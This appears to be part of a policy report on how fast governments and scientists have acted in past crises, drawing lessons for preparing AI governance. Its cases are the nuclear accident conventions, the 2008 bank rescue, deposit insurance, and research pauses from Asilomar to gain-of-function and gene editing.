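In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own text later that year. India, China and several other countries objected that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate talks, and they worried about the cost of replacements. Governments adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. Rich countries must cut their HFC use by 85% by 2036. Developing countries have until the mid-2040s to make similar cuts,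 and India and some other hot countries can start later.

Chatham House uses this case to argue for having treaties ready "off the shelf", because the American-led draft was ready years before countries agreed politically. It also credits informal discussions in which delegates could explore ideas without committing their governments. The draft may well have shortened the final bargaining. But it had been ready for about seven years, and countries eventually agreed without any sudden crisis, so the case is little evidence of how fast countries can adopt a finished text in an emergency.

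### The guidelines written after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, none of which harmed another country, and no treaty followed. But the accident revived a project at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. In the mid-1960s, its members had worked on a draft agreement to help each other in nuclear emergencies, but had given up.

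Early in 1982, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) prepare a convention. The agency's board asked experts to study the question instead. That year, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire indicated that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone. But the agency expected a treaty to take a long time. Its lawyers explain in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that it therefore began with advisory rules, which negotiators might later use for a binding agreement.

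The first set of rules, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), covered questions such as who commands a foreign rescue team and who pays for it. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered when to warn neighboring countries and what to tell them. Soviet experts attended the May 1984 meeting that drafted the second set.

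Less than two years later, the Soviet government failed to warn its neighbors about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On September 26, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on notification and another on assistance. Both resemble the guidelines closely:

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
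|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | Releases that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test in almost the same words |
| What to report | The facility, time and nature of the accident, the type of release, weather, protective measures, measurements | The same items, plus the cause |
| Whom to tell | Neighbors that have made an agreement | Any country that the accident may affect |
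| Who directs foreign helpers | The country that asked for help, while the helpers keep their own team leader | The same |
| Who pays | The country that asked for help, unless the two agree otherwise | The same, but helpers may work for free and must consider the needs of poorer countries |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with a right to opt out |

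All nine subjects in the assistance guidelines reappear in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), mostly in the same order. Even a minor clause about decontaminating borrowed equipment changed by only a few words. The main change was from "should" to "shall". The convention's preamble mentions the agency's work on the guidelines.

The assistance convention therefore drew heavily on text written after Three Mile Island. The notification convention took its test for which accidents must be reported, and most of its list of what information to share, from the guidelines, but it extended the duty to notify well beyond neighboring countries. Negotiators could also draw on agreements between pairs of European neighbors, which the lawyer Berthold Moser points to in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. Nobody can say how long the talks would have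 taken without these earlier texts, but five months would have been very little time to settle liability, immunity and costs from scratch.

### INPO and WANO

Nuclear companies also reused an arrangement from 1979. After Three Mile Island, American operators realized that one badly run plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It writes standards and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. It also tracks how plants perform and shares the results among members, so the managers of a weak plant have to answer to their peers. The institute is private, but a government regulator with the power to close plants backs it.

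Chernobyl showed nuclear operators elsewhere that an accident in one country could damage the industry in all of them. In 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They adopted INPO's main methods, including peer inspections, shared performance data and common standards, and put one of WANO's regional centers in Atlanta, where INPO is based. WANO has no world regulator behind it and depends more on its members' cooperation than INPO does. The companies took three years after Chernobyl to set up WANO, even though INPO, their model, had been running for almost ten years.

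### Existing text, existing institutions and what a treaty asks

| Date | Montreal Protocol | Kigali Amendment | Nuclear notification | Nuclear assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | 1974, for a US aerosol ban | 2009 at the latest | July 1982 at the latest | Mid-1960s |
| Worked-out design | April 1983, on a generous reading | 2009 | January 1985, as guidelines | January 1984, as guidelines |
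| Official consideration | 1975, in the United States | 2009 | 1982 | Mid-1960s |
| Adoption | September 1987 | October 2016 | September 1986 | September 1986 |
| Entry into force | January 1989 | January 2019 | October 1986 | February 1987 |
| Lead time | About 9 years | Under a year | About 2½ years | Almost 20 years |
| Waiting time | 4 years 5 months | About 7 years | 20 months | 32 months |

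The IAEA made the fast negotiations of 1986 possible. It had lawyers and nuclear engineers on its staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new organization during the Cold War. UNEP similarly hosted the ozone talks.

An institution alone was not enough, however. After Chernobyl, governments also wanted rules on how safely countries run their reactors and on who compensates the victims of an accident. These rules took far longer than the two conventions of 1986, even though the accident and the main agency were the same. Governments adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. Work on the liability treaties lasted from 1988 to 2004.

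The negotiators of the 1986 conventions had a text to start from, and the conventions required little of states. A country must report an accident that could affect others, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. A country that receives a request for help must reply promptly but may refuse. Governments could opt out of several clauses on immunity and liability, and each convention needed only three countries to bring it into force. Because both conventions had an early draft and modest requirements, we can't tell from them how much each factor sped up the process.

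The ozone case suggests that what a treaty demands strongly affects how long agreement takes. Three governments had drafted limits on CFCs by 1983, but agreement took more than four years because the treaty would restrict a profitable industry whose home governments defended it. Even then, negotiators needed trade rules, a grace period, and help from companies that expected to sell the replacements. A duty to report AI accidents would be closer to the nuclear conventions, while a limit on AI development would be closer to the ozone treaty.

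## Bank rescues, consumer protection and deposit insurance in financial crises

After Chernobyl, governments took five months to turn nuclear guidelines into treaties, but after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, American officials thought they had only days to keep other banks from failing. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on October 3, based on options that two officials had listed in a memo that spring. The crisis also led to a consumer protection agency that a law professor had proposed in a magazine in 2007. Members of Congress began introducing bills for federal deposit insurance in 1886, but Congress didn't pass one until the banking crisis of 1933.

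### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in July 2006 and soon had his staff preparing for a financial crisis. Three of his officials recall that in February 2008 he asked staff to develop a list of options with the Federal Reserve (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018, *Bank Capital, Phase 1*). The work became more urgent in mid-March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel of the Treasury wrote the resulting memo, "Break the Glass". Swagel (2009) says it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April.

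The memo treated the banks' problem as a shortage of capital. A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and it shrinks when loans go bad. Falling house prices had left banks with mortgage securities that they could not easily sell or value. The memo listed four ways to help:

- Buy the troubled mortgage assets.
- Insure the assets against further losses.
- Buy shares in the banks.
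- Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers default.

The memo's writers had in mind a $500 billion fund, partly because one estimate put American institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion. But Kashkari told Marketplace (*The man in charge of TARP*, 2018) that the memo was ten pages long, with "No details just concepts".

Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, found the memo reasonable but shelved it. Every option needed congressional approval, and the economy was still growing. Paulson's staff also feared that a failed request would set off the panic they wanted to prevent. Swagel saw that Congress would create such a fund only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

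### Thirteen days in Congress

Lehman's failure started a run on money market funds, which many investors had considered as safe as bank accounts. Investors withdrew about $200 billion in two weeks. On September 18, Paulson and Bernanke warned congressional leaders of a severe threat to the economy. Two days later, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. Kashkari recalled that officials wanted as much money as they could get and that Paulson judged how much Congress would accept.

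According to Swagel and Kashkari, only the memo listing the options existed months before the crisis. Gabsherm writes that the Treasury had drafted this three-page proposal by then. McCormick (2023) writes in *Break the Glass* that the memo "formed the bones" of the rescue, which is closer to Swagel and Kashkari's account. Officials had already compared the main choices, but they still had to write the legal text and work out how to run a program.

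One section of the short draft barred courts from reviewing anything the Treasury secretary did under the law. Congress responded by adding a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and audits by the Government Accountability Office. Swagel later called the sparse text a communications mistake.

On September 29, the House rejected an expanded bill 228 to 205. Members had told the Treasury that callers opposed it by 99 to 1. The S&P 500 stock index fell almost 9% that day, and Kashkari recalled that the calls then became more evenly divided. The House passed an amended version 263 to 171 on October 3, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

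### Why the Treasury bought shares instead

The Treasury had asked for money to buy assets, but it first used the money to buy shares in banks. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of loans and securities and owes $95 billion, so it has $5 billion of capital. If the government buys $3 billion of the securities at the value in the bank's accounts, the bank still has $5 billion of capital, because it has exchanged securities for an equal amount of cash. If the government instead buys $3 billion of new shares, capital rises to $8 billion. Asset purchases add capital only if the government pays more than the value in the accounts, or if its buying raises the market price of similar assets.

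Asset purchases would also have been slow. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury planned to set prices by auction. It could not have held the first auction before about December. After that, it expected to buy perhaps $5–10 billion a month, so spending the money could have taken two years or more.

Officials took four days, from October 9 to 13, to write the terms for buying bank shares. On October 13, Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury, and all nine accepted government capital. The shares normally carried no vote and paid 5% a year for five years, then 9%. The government also received warrants, or rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The program eventually invested in 707 institutions.

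Congress made the change possible by adding a second definition of a troubled asset. It covered any financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered necessary for financial stability. The Treasury later used the same definition to help carmakers.

Swagel maintains that Treasury Secretary Paulson meant to buy assets. He argues that no House Republican would have voted for a plan to buy shares, because opponents would have called it nationalization, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. But Jester and colleagues write that Paulson told Bush before the second House vote that buying shares would probably be necessary. If so, Paulson already expected the plan to change when Congress approved it.

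| Part of the memo | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Buy mortgage assets | The main purpose of the request to Congress, but Paulson dropped it in November 2008 |
| Insure assets | Used for $306 billion of assets at the bank Citigroup in November 2008 |
| Buy shares in banks | Became the main bank program in October 2008 |
| Refinance mortgages | Gave way to grants for preventing foreclosures |
| A fund of $500 billion | Became $700 billion |

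The memo's lasting contribution was a set of alternatives. When senior officials gave up on their first choice, they could turn to another option that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had discussed six months earlier.

### Did haste make the rescue worse?

The rescue cost far less than officials had feared. In the worst moments, Kashkari and his colleagues did not expect to get a single dollar back. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* puts the total cost at $31 billion, and the government recovered its last investment in September 2023. The office's earlier *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020) attributes most of the cost to foreclosure grants, the insurer AIG and the car industry, and finds a net gain on the other dealings with financial institutions. (Swagel was the office's director when it published both reports.)

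But a gain doesn't show that taxpayers got a fair price. A lender who charges 5% when others would charge 10% gives the borrower a subsidy, even if the loan is repaid in full. In September 2008, the investor Warren Buffett obtained a 10% dividend on his shares in Goldman Sachs, twice the government's initial rate. Researchers interviewed in the University of Michigan's *Q&A* (2020) called the rescue a bad deal for taxpayers and wanted future bailouts to require banks to share their gains once the economy recovers.

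Other critics doubted that the rescue did enough for the economy. Calomiris (2009) argued in the testimony *Principles That Should Have Guided TARP* that the government's programs were poorly designed, cost too much and did too little to revive lending. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

Haste explains some of these faults. Congress required firms that sold assets to hand over warrants on their own shares, which made the bids in the planned auctions hard to compare. It also barred the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. This stopped investors from buying securities cheaply from banks and reselling them to the Treasury, which would have helped banks get rid of those securities. Kashkari had guessed that he would need about a dozen staff, but within six months the Treasury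 had hired 140. A draft bill and a staffing plan written in the spring could have prevented some of this confusion.

Officials made the terms for the banks generous for a different reason. They wanted healthy banks to join, so that accepting help would not mark a bank as weak, but the government had no legal power to make them take its money. More time for drafting would not have changed the terms unless Congress had also been willing to compel banks to participate.

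The share purchases, which officials designed fastest, also seem to have worked better than the part they had planned for longer. The extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans, a measure of fear, fell from almost 3.5 percentage points in early October to about one point after the Treasury bought shares in the nine banks. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed new bank debt at the same time, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to the share purchases. Citigroup still needed more government capital in November.

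Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, describe TARP as "a variety of changing solutions to a set of evolving problems". Kashkari came to see such changes as a strength, and in *What the 2008 rescue package can teach us about today's relief bill* (2020) he advised officials spending COVID-19 relief money to act fast and on a large scale, and to change tactics without hesitation. But by early November 2008, the Treasury doubted that Congress would release the second half of the $700 billion, partly because the Treasury had already asked for money for one purpose and spent it on another.

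Lucas (2018) says the dominant view among academic economists is that the bailouts were necessary given the available alternatives, but finds no consensus. The objection about speed is therefore partly right. Better preparation would probably have produced a cleaner law, but it could not have removed the political limits on what Congress would pass.

Waiting for the crisis may also have done damage. To get the money, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the public how close the financial system was to collapse, and households and firms cut their spending soon afterward. Swagel thinks the way officials proposed the rescue must have contributed to the cuts, but that spending would probably have fallen anyway.

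### A consumer agency in three years

Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor with no access to the Treasury's planning, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an essay in the summer 2007 issue of the journal *Democracy*. She modeled it on the agency that had regulated household products since 1972. She pointed out that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down their house, but could refinance the house with a mortgage that had a one-in-five chance of putting them on the street.

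Warren argued that regulation depended too much on who made a loan. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision made 52% of subprime mortgages, the risky loans at the center of the later crisis. Bank regulators could act against some bad practices, but their main job was to keep banks sound. The commission she proposed would review mortgages, credit cards and other products, and could require changes before companies sold them. She was not optimistic about Congress, where bills against abusive mortgage lending had never got out of committee.

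The idea entered politics quickly. John Edwards put it in his platform for the 2008 presidential election, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. Warren and Tyagi (2008) repeated the proposal in *Protect Financial Consumers*, published in *Harper's Magazine* that November, when the mortgage crisis had made the issue far more urgent. Congress appointed Warren to chair the panel overseeing the bank rescue.

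In March 2009, members of both chambers introduced bills to create a commission with the name Warren had used. The Obama administration proposed its own version in June as part of a broader financial reform (*Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources*, 2009). Congress approved the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and it opened a year later.

The final design differed from Warren's in several ways. The bureau had a single director instead of a commission, and it drew its money from the Federal Reserve. It did not approve products before sale, and Congress exempted most car dealers and insurers. But it kept her central idea of one agency responsible for protecting borrowers.

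Three years were enough largely because seven federal agencies already had consumer protection powers, and Congress transferred most of those powers to the new bureau. The proposal was also easy to explain, and the crisis exposed the problem it described. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, and they could add the proposal to a large financial bill they were already writing.

Congress passed Dodd-Frank, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in the same month that the Senate gave up on a carbon price, although economists had worked on carbon pricing for decades longer. One likely reason is that the bureau's costs would fall first on lenders, whom much of the public blamed for the crisis, while a carbon price would raise household energy bills.

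Kashkari, who had left government by then, wondered whether anyone knew enough so soon after the crisis to redesign financial regulation. Opponents objected to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's independence. The Washington Free Beacon's *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency* (2017) complained about its $600 million budget, which Congress did not set each year. The Supreme Court upheld this funding arrangement in May 2024.

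A hostile president and Congress could still weaken the bureau without abolishing it. In February 2025, the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most work, and in April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals, and the government appealed. In July 2025, Congress cut the bureau's funding limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

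### Deposit insurance after almost fifty years of bills

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If customers think it may fail, each has reason to withdraw before the others, and their withdrawals can ruin a sound bank. Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush by guaranteeing deposits. It also lets a reckless bank attract money as easily as a careful one, because customers no longer need to worry about how the bank invests.

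New York set up the first state deposit insurance scheme in 1829, and five other states followed before the Civil War. Eight states, starting with Oklahoma, set up schemes after the banking panic of 1907, but all eight schemes had failed or closed by 1930. Most of these states depended heavily on farming, and when crop prices fell in the 1920s, too many banks failed at once for a single state's fund to repay their depositors.

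Members of Congress introduced about 150 bills for deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933. The panics of 1893 and 1907 did not lead to a federal guarantee, even though drafts existed. The Senate's version of the 1913 Federal Reserve Act included a guarantee, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. In May 1932, the House passed a deposit insurance bill by Henry Steagall of Alabama, who chaired its banking committee, but the Senate did not act on it.

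By March 1933, thousands of banks had failed, and most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals. The new president, Franklin Roosevelt, shut every bank in the country for several days. He opposed deposit insurance because it would cover bad banks as well as good ones. Large banks expected to pay for the failures of small ones, and the American Bankers Association fought the plan. State deposit insurance schemes had already failed, which gave these opponents evidence for their case.

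Supporters won because many voters had lost savings or feared losing them, and because small banks saw insurance as a way to compete with large ones. Steagall had an ally in Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican. Senator Carter Glass had long opposed a guarantee, but he accepted one in a bill that also contained reforms he wanted. Roosevelt signed the bill on June 16. Insurance began on January 1, 1934, with a limit of $2,500 per depositor. About 4,000 banks suspended business in 1933, while only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

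Congress passed the bill creating the FDIC about three months after Roosevelt took office, but federal deposit insurance bills had been introduced over the previous 47 years, and Roosevelt, a popular president, opposed the idea. Galston and McElvein's description of the FDIC's creation as "rapid, crisis-driven, consensual adoption" omits both the earlier bills and his opposition. In Polsby's terms, deposit insurance was an incubated idea that Congress adopted as quickly as an acute one.

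The decades of bills helped more with the arguments than with the exact text. Legislators knew the main objections and could see from the state schemes that a fund had to cover more than one regional economy. But Congress did not adopt deposit insurance until a crisis gave supporters enough votes to overcome opposition from the president and the large banks.

### What made speed possible

| Date | Bank rescue | Consumer bureau | Deposit insurance |
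|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | September 2008 | Summer 2007 | 1886 at the latest, for a federal plan |
| Worked-out design | September 2008, on a generous reading | March 2009, on a generous reading | 1886, on a generous reading |
| Official consideration | By April 2008, in private | June 2009 | 1913 at the latest |
| Adoption | October 2008 | July 2010 | June 1933 |
| Entry into force | October 2008 | July 2011 | January 1934 |
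| Lead time | Days in public, or five months from the memo | About 2 years | At most 27 years |
| Waiting time | 13 days | 13 months | At least 20 years |

The insiders, Kashkari and Swagel, got the fastest result with the least finished draft. They worked for the official who would ask Congress for the money, so they did not have to persuade an agency to adopt their ideas. Warren needed two years, a sympathetic administration and a large bill already in progress. Supporters of deposit insurance had complete drafts for decades but lacked the votes to overcome organized opposition until 1933.

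In 2008, officials could also do a great deal before Congress acted, using existing powers listed in *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis* (Liang and Metrick, 2018). The Federal Reserve could lend to banks and, in extreme conditions, to other companies, as it did when AIG nearly failed. The FDIC could guarantee more than ordinary deposits if the whole system was in danger, and it used this power to guarantee new bank debt. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds with an emergency fund it already controlled.

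Lawyers had also prepared for emergencies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Doomsday Book* (2006) collected template documents that its staff might need in a hurry. The bank kept it on paper and on CD-ROMs in case the power or the network failed, although the instructions depended on working computers and printers.

Officials and their critics disagreed about the limits of existing powers. Paulson and Bernanke maintained that they had no authority to save Lehman because it was insolvent. Swagel concedes that the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent against the firm's remaining assets, which might have allowed a more orderly failure.

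When the agencies needed a new law, they had to persuade only one legislature. In July 2008, Paulson asked for the power to support the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the bill became law 17 days later. No foreign government had to approve that law, the bank rescue or either of the new agencies. By contrast, the World Health Organization's members are still negotiating the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

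Chatham House attributes the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials could act quickly. It recommends preparing for an AI crisis by investing in safety institutes and agreements that governments negotiate in advance. The comparison with 2008 is useful for thinking about institutions but weaker for thinking about incentives. The Treasury got nine banks to cooperate in one afternoon by offering them cheap capital, while a slowdown would mean AI companies giving up profitable work.

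## Pauses in biological research since 1974

In the summer of 1974, molecular biologists held off on experiments they wanted to do because some of them feared what the work might create. Scientists and their funders have halted biological research several times since, and these halts resemble an AI slowdown more closely than a bank rescue or a carbon tax does. The 1974 halt took about three months to arrange and ended seven months later. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain virus research, and it didn't lift the pause for more than three years. Scientists have also called for an international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, but governments have not adopted one.

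### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the part that worried his critics most. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts the episode. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules for recombinant DNA research.

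By June 1973, a new technique had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help. He met six colleagues at MIT on April 17, 1974, and they decided to ask for a halt.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might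 never happen because of the delay.

Many scientists disliked the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Like the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, it had no inspectors, so the evidence of compliance is that nobody has reported a violation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter limits in a 16-page memorandum to colleagues.

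### Why researchers could stop so quickly

The field was small and new. Several of the signers, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the experiments that caused the alarm, so the halt applied to their own work as well as other people's. The letter covered only part of the field and named the meeting at which scientists would reconsider the halt.

The NIH could also enforce whatever rules followed, because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold the money. It had no such power over foreign or privately funded laboratories, whose scientists complied voluntarily.

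Companies had little to lose from the moratorium in 1974. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that products took longer to arrive than scientists expected and multiplied only from the mid-1980s. But commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied to patent Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The same halt would probably have met much stronger opposition a few years later.

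### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulators. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

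The organizers worked through the night on a statement. The next morning, a large majority agreed that research should resume with safeguards, although some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter asking for the halt. Cohen said he could not support a text whose final wording he hadn't seen.

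The NIH's new advisory committee first met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines came out in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, an approach that scientists had developed further at Asilomar. The NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978, so the slowdown lasted almost four and a half years, including the seven-month halt.

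Scientists used the seven months mainly to design precautions. They could not learn much about the dangers of the work because, as Fredrickson points out, many of the answers had to come from the experiments they had stopped. An AI pause could have the same problem if developers need more capable systems to answer their safety questions.

The feared hazards never appeared. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a voluntary halt can contain a real danger. It also doesn't show that the halt was a mistake, since nobody could have known in 1974 that the hazards wouldn't appear.

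The guidelines have lasted much longer than the fears that prompted them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and loosens the rules for low-risk work.

### Did scientists keep the questions narrow to stay in control?

Critics raised this objection during the conference. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, argued in an open letter that scientists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies but did not formally discuss the letter.

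The organizers had limited the meeting to the safety of the experiments. They left out the ethics of altering human genes and did not invite people with the expertise to discuss weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. The Soviet Union, whose scientists attended, was then secretly expanding a weapons program that drew on the new genetics. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, which people still hold up as an example to follow.

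Berg and Singer reply that they chose the agenda deliberately, because they had only a few days and genetic engineering of humans was still speculative. Berg (2004) adds in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, against their own interests, and by letting reporters watch them argue.

The critics are probably right about the motive. Berg himself writes that participants had an interest in not leaving the rules to others, and the scientists did avoid restrictive national legislation. But the narrow agenda also made it possible for scientists who disagreed about safety precautions to reach a compromise within four days, which they could hardly have done on the ethics of human genetic engineering. The harder questions had no similar meeting for decades.

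### The gain-of-function pauses

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how it could evolve or to prepare vaccines. In late 2011, the public learned that laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, but it lasted a year. Governments and the World Health Organization used the time to discuss publication and safety, and the United States issued a new oversight policy in March 2012. As in 1974, nobody could enforce the halt everywhere, but funders could refuse to pay for further work.

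The next pause followed several accidents in American government laboratories. In June 2014, the CDC revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents came from gain-of-function research, but they weakened the argument that leading laboratories could be trusted with such research. Also in July, a group of scientists called for limits on creating dangerous new pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks.

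On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Officials commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and an advisory board published its recommendations in May 2016. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and replaced it with a special review of risky projects before funding. Only a few projects ever went through this review.

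Reason (2025) observes that laboratory accidents were once a mainstream concern, before arguments about the origin of COVID-19 polarized the subject. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Universities had already prepared for it when President Trump signed an executive order on May 5 requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately and to suspend work that might fall into that category.

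The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A new independent board must review borderline projects. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is covered, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it is not. Violators can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

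The ban applies only to laboratories that take federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, although a White House group is supposed to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

Microbiologists object that the categories are too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk banning research that helps prevent disease. Even Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

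Lipsitch's comment appears in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), which also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review board is running. The policy sets deadlines for guidance in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. Officials are still settling how to tell which projects should have been stopped.

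### The proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this far easier after 2012. In March 2015, two groups of scientists published appeals in *Nature* and *Science* against creating children this way. Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, joined the appeal in *Science*. *Trust in Science* points out that events followed the same order as in the 1970s, with private discussions, a published appeal and then a large conference. That December, the conference's organizers declared it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad social agreement.

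Nobody could enforce that statement. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. On March 13, 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called for a global moratorium in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues). They wanted each country to promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. The proposal would have covered pregnancies but not laboratory research or treatments that affect only the patient (Getz and Dellaire 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*).

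The NIH supported the call. But Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, did not sign and instead backed efforts by science academies to develop international standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019). BioNews' *call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, because he worked in secret and defied a clear consensus. Their argument is good against relying on a voluntary moratorium, but weaker against a law with criminal penalties.

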